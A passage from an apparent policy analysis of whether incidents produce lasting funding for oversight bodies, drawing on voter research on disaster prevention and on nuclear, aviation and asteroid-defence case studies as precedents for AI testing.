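All these accounts are easier to apply to past events than to future ones. Analysts often conclude that a policy window was open because a law passed, and call an event "focusing" because people paid attention to it. Case selection adds to the difficulty. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied crises after which regulation typically changed in some way. Suppose nine out of ten of those crises had a ready proposal beforehand. If nine out of ten crises that led to no regulatory change also had one, the proposal made no difference, but researchers who studied only the first group could not detect this.

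The best reply is that an observer can check for the conditions before an incident, by finding out whether a bill exists for a given hazard, which agency would run the programme and which groups would defend it. The theory then makes a testable prediction that, after an incident, programmes for hazards that meet all three conditions should keep more of their new funding than programmes for hazards that meet none. Some of the research also avoids the problem of selected cases, because Peters and Hogwood, and Jones and colleagues, examined organisational and budget changes whether or not a crisis came first.

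That reply only partly succeeds, because the two studies support the claims that activity outlasts its peak and that budgets jump, but do not test the three conditions. A test would rate many hazards on those conditions in advance and compare the ratings with later budgets. The conditions also give little indication of when an incident will occur or whether it will hold the public's attention, so they are probably more useful for judging whether an increase will last than for predicting one.

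## Whether voters reward prevention and what politicians assume

Legislators have more reason to keep funding an oversight body after news coverage fades if voters reward them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that most Americans say they would put prevention first. In this research, "preparedness" and "prevention" mean much the same thing, which is spending before a disaster to avoid or soften it. The two results are compatible if voters rarely learn which politicians funded prevention.

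### Relief, preparedness and presidential votes

Healy and Malhotra combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes for nearly all 3,141 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

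They then estimated this equation:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

Damage and spending cover the three years before each election and enter the model as ln(dollars per person + 1), which keeps a few counties with very large payments from dominating the result. The county effect accounts for permanent features of a place, such as being on a hurricane coast, and the year effect accounts for national conditions, such as the state of the economy. The coefficient b therefore shows whether the president's party does better in a county when relief is unusually high for that county.

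In the fuller version of the equation, b was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gains 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at the top of its 95% range, the same rise in preparedness spending would add only about 0.1 points, which rules out a reward close to the one for relief.

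Voters rewarded only relief paid directly, mostly to individuals, and not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for why voters did not reward preparedness. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president had paid is an unlikely cause. They rewarded large projects no more than small ones. The researchers had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

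Politicians mostly acted in line with these incentives. Relief spending rose from $5.00 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 a person, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly about terrorism.

Relief spending doesn't always help an incumbent. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that early reports of a bungled response mattered more than the money that followed. Gasper and Reeves (2011) similarly found in *Make it Rain?* that voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage but react more strongly to how officials respond.

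Timing may also matter, at least for mayors. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025), a working paper on American mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021, found that a disaster in the same quarter as the election raised the incumbent's vote share by more than 6 points. Earlier disasters had no detectable effect. Healy and Malhotra, by contrast, found that relief in the final year counted about as much as relief over three years. Voters may remember relief for longer than they remember the disaster, though the two studies also cover different offices and periods.

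### How $1 of preparedness becomes $15

In a separate regression, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending in the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1% more preparedness led to 0.105% less damage in the current cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles is $6.7 million. The saving in one cycle for each $1 spent is:

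49.4 ÷ 6.7 = $7.37

A flood wall continues to prevent damage in later cycles, but those savings are worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that the works lose about 6% of their effectiveness a year. Adding up the savings from all future four-year cycles gives:

7.37 ÷ (1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴ − 1) = 7.37 ÷ 0.48 = about $15

The estimate is imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105% is 0.042, which gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 of avoided damage per $1 spent, not counting uncertainty about the interest and depreciation rates. But even $3 would be a good return.

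The $15 is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If agencies built the most urgent flood defences first, the next dollar would achieve less. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra $1 per person before the 2000 election, about $291 million in total, would have brought a net benefit of about $4 billion at the average return, but they expect the true figure to be lower. The method needs decades of damage records from many places, which AI lacks, so nobody can assume that an AI testing body would save $15 for every $1 in its budget.

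### Why rational voters might punish higher spending

Voters who give no credit for prevention could be acting sensibly rather than short-sightedly. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. In the model, fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. As Gilens and colleagues describe the argument, voters fear that politicians will misuse the money.

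A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A hundred towns each have a mayor in the first of two possible terms. Eighty mayors are honest and want what is best for residents, and 20 want to steer contracts to friends. Residents know these proportions but not which kind of mayor they have.

1. In the first term, each mayor chooses a small or a full prevention programme. An honest mayor's full programme would leave residents $3 million better off than a small one.
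2. In the second term a mayor no longer faces an election, so a self-serving one will waste $20 million.
3. All 80 honest mayors choose the small programme in the first term. So do 15 of the self-serving mayors, who want to keep the job and profit later. The other five cannot wait and choose the full programme for the sake of the contracts.
4. Residents see the size of the programme and decide whether to keep the mayor or elect a challenger. One challenger in five is self-serving.

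| Residents' choice | Chance that this person is self-serving | Expected waste next term |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a mayor with a small programme | 15 in 95, or 16% | $3.2 million |
| Keep a mayor with a full programme | 5 in 5, or 100% | $20 million |
| Elect a challenger | 20% | $4 million |

Residents therefore re-elect all 95 mayors with small programmes, knowing that every one of them spent too little, and remove the five who spent more. Even an honest mayor who cares only about residents can foresee this and will choose the small programme. A full programme would give residents $3 million, but it would also hand the office to a challenger, which would cost residents an expected $4 million.

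The outcome changes if a self-serving mayor can steal less. Suppose auditors limit the waste to $10 million. Electing a challenger now costs residents an expected $2 million, so honest mayors would rather fund the full programme and risk losing office. Once many honest mayors do this, a full programme is no longer a sign of bad motives, and residents have no reason to punish it.

In an experiment, Andrews, Delton and Kline (*Who Do You Trust?*, 2023) found that people do respond to such rules. Players acting as citizens could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster, and a player acting as leader, who knew the true cost, could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less when the leader could profit from any excess. According to UConn Today, the players were students in groups of five, playing for real money. Unlike these players, a voter looking at a flood-control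 budget usually doesn't know whether the leader stands to gain.

Another model suggests that politicians might do too much. In Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, voters see whether the incumbent acted against a threat but may never learn whether action was necessary. Let p be the chance of disaster, which a competent incumbent knows, and y the chance that the truth stays hidden after she acts. If she does nothing, she keeps office only if no disaster comes, with probability 1 − p. If she acts, she keeps office if the truth stays hidden or if it turns out that the danger was real, with probability y + (1 − y)p. Acting is the better choice for her when:

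p > (1 − y) ÷ (2 − y)

If voters always learn the truth, the politician acts only when disaster is more likely than not. If they learn it half the time, she acts when the risk is above 33%, and if they never learn it, she acts on any risk above zero. This result holds when voters judge only whether the decision looks right. If they also try to judge her competence, she makes worse decisions, because she ignores what she knows and either always acts or never acts.

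In this model, uncertainty about whether a disaster would have happened protects the politician who acted to prevent it, contrary to the common view that nobody gets credit for a disaster that did not happen. But the model assumes that voters always see what the politician did, which is a large assumption when the federal government spends about $1 a person on preparedness over three years.

### Surveys in which voters prefer prevention

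Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 about prevention and relief. In the 2021 survey, 69% would prioritise prevention over relief and 20% would do the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government also supported prevention. Respondents did not consider the risk of misspent funds an especially strong reason to prefer relief, which is evidence against distrust being the main reason for low spending on prevention.

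The researchers also tried to change people's minds by showing them nine reasons to prioritise prevention and ten to prioritise relief, in random order. When respondents had read only the arguments in favour, support averaged 0.80 for prevention and 0.61 for relief on a scale from 0 to 1. After they had read both sets, support averaged 0.72 and 0.55, so the gap narrowed only from 0.19 to 0.17.

In the most relevant test, respondents considered a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. In others, the governor had left spending unchanged to avoid the tax rises and cuts. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and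 1.5 for relief.

These answers could reflect the pandemic, since the first survey took place in 2021. By 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, twice as much as support for relief, but respondents still strongly preferred to prioritise prevention.

People may also say in surveys that they want prevention and then refuse to pay for it. To check this, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. They found 12, of which 11 were referendums that legislatures put on general-election ballots. Voters approved 82% of these, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. But with only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the comparison shows only that prevention measures are about as popular as others.

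One of the 12 was California's Proposition 1E of 2006, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control. A poll two weeks earlier put support at 59.6% of those with an opinion, and the measure won 64.3% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra attribute the result to Hurricane Katrina, which supporters cited on the ballot paper. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, where voters had not suffered the hurricane and stood to gain little from the flood defences because most of the money would be spent elsewhere.

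Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues read this as support for preparedness, while Bechtel and Mannino read it as reluctance to invest for the long term, since the figure is significantly below half. The first reading is more natural because, by Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal agencies spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. The median respondent therefore wanted preparedness to get a far larger share than it received.

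People who had lived through a disaster were no more willing to pay for preparedness than others, whether researchers measured their experience by their own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. But information had more effect. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated about $5 million more to preparedness on average. A lack of victims may therefore be less of an obstacle to public support than it seems, if someone can explain what the spending would achieve.

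### What legislators believe about their voters

For *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on the study, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief. Gilens and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Canada, where local officials who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more supportive of long-term investment.

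Politicians' belief that voters don't reward prevention may sustain itself. A legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it and give no credit. The election results then appear to confirm the belief. Past elections would not reveal the error, because they took place while politicians were saying little about prevention.

Publicity can change what officials support. In an experiment described by Gilens and colleagues, researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failed infrastructure. These officials became more willing to back repairs that required a large tax increase. They may have expected voters to blame them for the next flood, or the coverage may have made the problem seem more serious.

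### Support without credit

The surveys and ballot measures told voters exactly what they would be paying for, but a presidential election doesn't. Few people could name a flood-control grant in their county, let alone the administration that paid for it. This is probably the main reason prevention does well in surveys but wins no votes in elections. Project Impact, the disaster programme that the Bush administration ended in 2001, offers a little support for this explanation. It worked openly with local leaders and businesses, and between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' vote share changed by 1.9% more in their favour in its counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

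Voters' failure to notice prevention may not fully explain why they don't reward it. If it did, the largest projects should have earned at least some reward, and they did not. This evidence is weak, because even a large levee programme can get little coverage.

The hypothetical governor also had no opponent and no record on crime or schools. Respondents knew little beyond the disaster spending, its cost and whether they were supposed to have voted for the governor before. In a real election, someone who prefers prevention may still choose a candidate based on the economy. The 9.9 points are therefore better evidence that voters like prevention than of how many votes it would win.

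The evidence that voters punish prevention is even weaker. Healy and Malhotra's coefficient was slightly negative but could easily have arisen by chance, and the hypothetical governor gained support despite raising taxes. Gailmard and Patty's model could still be right if punishment is rare in the data because incumbents who fear it avoid spending enough to provoke it, but that would make the model hard to test with election results.

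### An incident with no victims

An AI system that breaks into a company's computers may leave no families who need relief payments, which are the response that wins votes in Healy and Malhotra's data. The studies suggest different answers about what politicians will do when they cannot offer relief. None of the studies examined such a case, so the predictions below extend their findings.

| Account | Prediction for an incident with no victims and no relief | Evidence against it |
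|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Nobody gains votes by funding oversight, so officials' own views and lobbying decide | Politicians who funded oversight gain votes |
| Gailmard and Patty | Incumbents keep spending low because a large increase looks suspicious | Voters accept large increases that have few controls |
| Fishman and Klunover | Incumbents act even on small risks if voters see the decision but cannot tell whether it was needed | Incumbents do nothing although voters are watching |
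| Gilens and colleagues | Funding oversight wins votes if voters learn who supported it | Heavy publicity brings no reward |
| Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor | Legislators do too little because they underestimate public support | Legislators who know their voters' views still refuse |

Healy and Malhotra's account implies that when an incident requires no relief, prevention has less competition for money and attention, but voters are no more likely to reward it. Legislators could fund a larger testing body or ignore the incident without losing votes, so companies and advocates could influence their decision.

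In the mayor example, news that a danger exists would change nothing by itself, because residents already know the town spends too little. An incident would have to raise the benefit of a full programme above the $4 million that residents expect to lose with a challenger. A harmless incident may not be alarming enough to do that. Independent audits might do more for an oversight budget than further warnings.

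If voter ignorance is the problem, a legislator can use an incident to publicize a vote for funding while reporters are already covering the subject. The reward would depend on a rival or a journalist reminding voters of that vote at the next election. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about past losses can build support for preparedness, but an incident without victims leaves few losses to cite. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes "cost conflation", a tendency to assume that expensive problems have expensive solutions. If this also works in reverse, voters who see little damage may think a small budget is enough.

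A harmless incident can still help an official who has already paid for safeguards. Fishman and Klunover give the example of a floodgate that lets a little water through. The leak proves that the flood was real and the gate was needed. An oversight body that caught a dangerous AI system before release could offer similar proof if it were free to publish its findings.

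## Laws and funding sources that outlast attention

Voters rarely notice who paid for prevention, so an oversight body is safer if it does not have to justify itself to politicians every year. A legislature can protect it by writing its duties into law, funding it with fees from the firms it oversees, or placing it inside a large agency that has its own reasons to keep it. An industry can also pay for its own watchdog. The United States has decades of experience with these arrangements in nuclear power, aviation and asteroid defence, which provides long records to compare.

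### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, but the control-room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency water because the system seemed to be filling up, and part of the core melted.

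The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, found no detectable health effects from the accident at Three Mile Island. According to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. About 140,000 people left home anyway, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that has studied the accident as a precedent for AI policy. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. Most people therefore saw the accident as a disaster that almost happened, a view that Dillon and her colleagues associate with greater caution.

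President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. The commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence and that operators train at accredited institutions, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led a separate inquiry for the NRC, which reached many of the same conclusions.

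The NRC opened a 24-hour operations centre and required plants to report significant events to it immediately. Plants had to test their emergency plans in regular drills, and the NRC moved its enforcement staff into a separate office. It also placed at least two inspectors at every plant, who live nearby and work only there. The inspector programme was the kind of ready proposal that Kingdon describes, because the NRC had launched it in 1978, the year before the accident.

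These changes lasted partly because many of them became rules that plants had to follow. A company that skips an emergency drill breaks a rule even if Congress is no longer paying attention to the 1979 accident. To drop such a rule, the NRC normally has to propose the change in public and defend it.

Within nine months of the accident, reactor operators had also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it themselves, and it later became a model for an international body. INPO inspects plants, sets standards and shares detailed performance measures among its members, so the managers of a badly run plant have to face their peers. Operators had a strong reason to pay for this, since an accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. But INPO's authority depends on its members' consent, and it has no legal power to shut down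 a reactor.

### Who pays the nuclear regulator

Taxpayers covered most of the NRC's costs for a decade after the accident. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 then required the agency to recover approximately 100% of its budget from the companies it licenses, and later laws exempted some of its work. In its *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal 2026, the NRC asked for $971.5 million, of which fees would supply $819.4 million, or 84%. Taxpayers still pay for work that no particular licensee should have to fund, such as preparing to regulate advanced reactors and supporting university nuclear programmes.

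Congress still sets the agency's total budget every year, and the fees replace money that would otherwise come from taxes. Net spending figures can therefore be misleading, because they leave out whatever the fees cover. USAFacts, which compiles government statistics, shows the agency's net federal spending falling 89%, from $1.51 billion in 1980 to $169 million in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. But the agency's total budget for 2025 was $944 million, a little over 60% of the 1980 figure.

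Even that comparison is weak evidence of the accident's effect. The series begins in 1980, after the first budget decisions that followed the meltdown, so it has no baseline for calculating what share of the increase is still in place. The NRC was also overseeing the construction of dozens of reactors in 1980, and most of that work disappeared over the following decade, so some decline was reasonable.

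More recent figures show that fees do not protect a regulator from cuts. The table combines the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) with the NRC's slides on its previous budget request.

| Fiscal year | Total budget ($ million, not adjusted for inflation) | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 940 | 3,396 |
| 2025 | 944 | 2,921 |
| 2026 | 971 | 2,802 |
| 2027 (request) | 892 | 2,606 |

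If Congress accepts the 2027 budget request, the NRC will have lost 23% of its staff in ten years, while its budget will have fallen by 5% before adjusting for inflation.

Fees change who gains from a budget cut. The request would reduce the NRC's budget by $79 million. If fees cover 84% of that amount, licensees would save about $67 million and taxpayers about $12 million, though the actual split depends on which work the agency drops. A legislator who wants to reduce the deficit therefore has little reason to cut the NRC's budget, but the companies that pay its fees have more reason to want a cut.

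### The cost of nuclear oversight

Nuclear plants spend staff time on oversight as well as paying fees for it. The R Street Institute's *Nuclear Agency’s Budget Doesn’t Get Cut* reports that an average plant needs 86 full-time employees just to handle the paperwork the NRC requires. The institute, a think tank that favours limited government, also complains that the agency kept its budget when its workload fell. The staffing figure covers all NRC requirements, including those that predate 1979, so it does not measure the burden added by the response to Three Mile Island. But it does illustrate a drawback of durable oversight, which preserves wasteful rules along with useful ones.

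The accident also led Congress and the NRC's leaders to prioritize safety at existing reactors over licensing new ones, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The Option Space notes that companies cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984 and that the NRC approved no new ones until 2012. It attributes much of the lasting effect on the industry to the public's sense of danger, since the release of radiation was negligible.

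The accident in March 1979 cannot have caused the whole decline in reactor orders, which was nearly complete by the end of 1978. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered in the five years before the accident. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made plants that took a decade to build very expensive.

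The accident could still have prevented a recovery. New safety requirements forced companies to redesign plants already under construction, which added delay and interest costs, and public opposition made further delay more likely. Most likely, economics ended the boom in orders, and the accident then made half-finished plants easier to abandon and new ones harder to propose. Neither side can settle how much each factor contributed, because nobody can observe the 1980s without the accident.

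### NASA's confidential reports

One near miss in aviation changed almost nothing until the same mistake killed people. In the autumn of 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and it narrowly missed a mountaintop. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place and crashed, killing everyone on board.

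According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the first airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. *Secret is safe*, published by AOPA, an association of private pilots, adds that the airline, United, had reported the incident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information and did not pass it on.

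The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and hazards in confidence, and analysts remove names before they share the lessons. NASA runs the system because NASA has no power to punish anyone, and people who file a report usually escape FAA penalties for an honest error. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine industries and found that few systems both encourage learning and hold people accountable, since people who fear a fine tend not to report.

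By this measure of survival, the system is a success. It has operated for fifty years, has received more than 2.3 million reports and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts. Its funding has been much less impressive:

- NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that funding had not kept pace with reports, which had nearly doubled since 1988, according to Aviation Week's *Flat Funding*.
- AIN's *Trade Groups Move To Stop ASRS Funding Cut* (2007) describes an FAA warning that it might withhold the money because of "budgetary shortfalls". The amount at stake was $400,000, according to Aviation Week.
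- Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that it had been "flat-funded since 1997". Analysts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them.

The contracts to run the system have grown in stated value, although the last two also cover a similar system for railways and all of the five-year sums are ceilings. NASA awarded one for $9.1 million in 2004, according to SAM Daily's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and Related Systems* (2004), and one for up to $18.5 million over five years in 2010, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Awards Aviation Safety Reporting System Contract*. The next two were worth up to $33.9 million in 2016 and up to $38.4 million in 2024, according to NASA's announcements. In a September 2025 filing, NASA put the contract cost of processing reports at about $3 million a year for each system. It expected up to 126,000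 aviation reports a year, which works out at about $24 a report.

The system probably survived because it is cheap and its users benefit personally. Pilots who report a mistake receive some protection from punishment, so their associations have a reason to defend the programme beyond a general interest in safety. Two trade groups wrote to the FAA as soon as it threatened the funding. NASA asked for public comments in 2025 and received 640, overwhelmingly in support. Project Impact, the disaster programme that ended in 2001, cost more and had few supporters who stood to lose anything themselves.

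### Near misses and deaths at one airport

The reporting system collected warnings about the risk of a collision near Washington's National Airport for years but did not prevent one. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing airliner.

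Near misses had been common. Michigan Public (2025), citing findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported that helicopters and airliners came close to each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, when the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. That is about one such encounter for every 11,000 flights, or roughly two a month.

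The most detailed account of what officials did with such records is the NTSB analysis that the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, presented to Congress. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes an automated FAA system that flagged risky encounters and produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period. The reviewers had focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, but aircraft could come dangerously close to each other without anyone breaking one.

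Other organisations had only part of the evidence. The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the FAA's radar-based measurements. The Army did not take part in the national programme for sharing safety data. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and when one found out, it changed its procedures.

Some controllers recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that section of the route. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and its members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the term for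 hazards on the ground.

In 2024, Congress approved ten more daily flights at National Airport, and lawmakers apparently did not know about the near misses there, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

After the Washington collision, the FAA immediately restricted helicopter traffic. On 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision, it removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts, a change controllers had sought for more than a decade. The FAA also changed its position on equipment that shows pilots the broadcast positions of nearby aircraft. In November 2024 it had declined an NTSB recommendation to require more of this equipment, made after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska. After the Washington collision, an FAA official testified that the agency supported a broad requirement.

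This is an unusually clean comparison, because the near misses and the deaths involved the same place, agency and hazard. It suggests that deaths can force a change that years of near misses do not. But the collision was also much better known. It was national news that night, whereas most of the near misses were recorded in databases that few people could search. The comparison therefore cannot show what Congress would have done if it had read about 85 serious encounters in 2024. The Alaska collision was fatal too, so deaths alone may not be enough if they are few and far from the capital.

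After the deaths, Congress also provided money. In July 2025 it gave the FAA about $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control, in a one-off measure separate from the agency's yearly budget. The collision can't account for the whole sum, because radar and radio failures at Newark that spring had added to the pressure and the FAA had wanted new equipment for years. The regular budget has barely changed since. Broderick, in *FAA Budget Request Is Slight Reduction From Current Year*, gives $22.57 billion for fiscal 2026 and a request of $22.35 billion for 2027, although funding for daily operations would rise by 3.5%. The spending can't be judged against the three-year test for sustained investment until 2028.

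The FAA missed the danger even though it had stable funding and already had the data. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025) notes that a dedicated trust fund, supplied by taxes on tickets and fuel, pays for most federal aviation programmes. Moving a helicopter route also costs very little, so a lack of money does not explain the failure. The airport lacked an official with a clear duty to look for dangerous patterns and the authority to act on them. FAA rules required yearly reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for the Washington chart.

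### Asteroids and the Chelyabinsk explosion

On 15 February 2013, an object 18 metres across exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. It injured more than 1,000 people, many of them when windows broke, but killed nobody. NASA's spending on finding dangerous asteroids doubled in the next fiscal year and had roughly quadrupled by 2018, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the explosion caused the increase.

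The budget documents point to a different cause. The table's figures come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) and are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. DART is the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft that struck an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

| Fiscal year | White House request | Actual budget | Part for DART |
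|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 (explosion in February) | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

The budget had already risen more than fivefold between 2009 and 2012. As Dreier points out, the White House had also settled its 2014 request before the Chelyabinsk explosion. Congress approved that request afterwards, so the explosion may have made the vote easier, but it did not prompt the request.

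The budget rose by $29.6 million between 2012 and 2016, but the explosion can explain little of that rise if NASA's earlier plans are the baseline. If NASA would otherwise have stayed at the $40.5 million it had already requested, only $9.5 million of the rise came from later decisions. DART took $6.4 million of that $9.5 million, leaving about $3 million for everything else.

NASA's plans for astronauts explain more of the growth. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return to the Moon and proposed sending people to an asteroid instead. NASA then had to find a suitable asteroid, and gave this as one reason for the larger search in its budget request. The increase for 2014 supported a plan to bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* also credits a 2005 law that required NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across by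 2020. But Congress provided no money for this, and spending stayed below $4 million a year for most of the next five years.

Local interests helped later. Congress began funding DART in fiscal 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks this was probably because a laboratory in Maryland would manage it and had no other planetary mission to follow the one it was finishing. In 2017 NASA cancelled its plan to move an asteroid, but the search for asteroids continued. By then the search had its own office, and it soon had its own budget line.

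Spending reached $137.8 million in fiscal 2023 and about $200 million a year by 2024, according to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*. The society, which campaigns for space exploration, still called the programme's hold on its resources "tenuous". SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reported that NASA had proposed delaying its asteroid-hunting telescope, NEO Surveyor, by two years. The delay saved money in the short term but helped raise the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

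The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that management of the asteroid programme had hardly grown since 2014, when one full-time civil servant ran the programme on a budget of $40 million. In May 2025 there was still only one, helped by a contractor. Five years after the deadline, NASA had found about 45% of the asteroids that the 2005 law covers, which was half the target. Observatories were putting off maintenance, and one needed to replace two old cameras.

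A programme inside a large agency is also exposed to that agency's budget problems. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cut NASA's budget by 24% and its science programmes, which include planetary defence, by 47%, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. Congress rejected most of the cut to science for fiscal 2026. NASA's spending has since become harder to track, because its 2027 request leaves out what the agency spent in the last completed year. The Planetary Society calls this "a historic departure" that prevents a line-by-line comparison.

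### How well each arrangement held up

Standing rules combined with compulsory fees have the best record of keeping government inspectors at work. Resident inspectors have been at American reactors for nearly fifty years, including long periods when few voters thought about nuclear safety. The fees can't be the whole explanation, because Congress did not require them to cover nearly all of the agency's budget until eleven years after the Three Mile Island accident. Before then, the rules and the daily need to supervise working reactors kept the agency going. This ranking is tentative because it rests on only one or two examples of each arrangement, all from one country.

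INPO has lasted almost as long, and Congress cannot cut its budget. But this model needs an industry whose members all suffer when one of them fails, and it leaves the government dependent on a body it does not control. Planetary defence against asteroids has no industry to fund it and has to rely on taxes, so its supporters looked for allies inside NASA and in Congress. That approach brought the fastest growth of any of these cases, but it made the budget depend on other people's priorities.

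A legal duty without money achieved the least at first. But the 2005 asteroid law set a 90% target, which gave the inspector general a way to measure NASA's progress twenty years later. In 2022, Congress also ordered NASA to report every year until it reaches that target. A precise duty can therefore keep a failure visible even when it does not provide the money to correct it.

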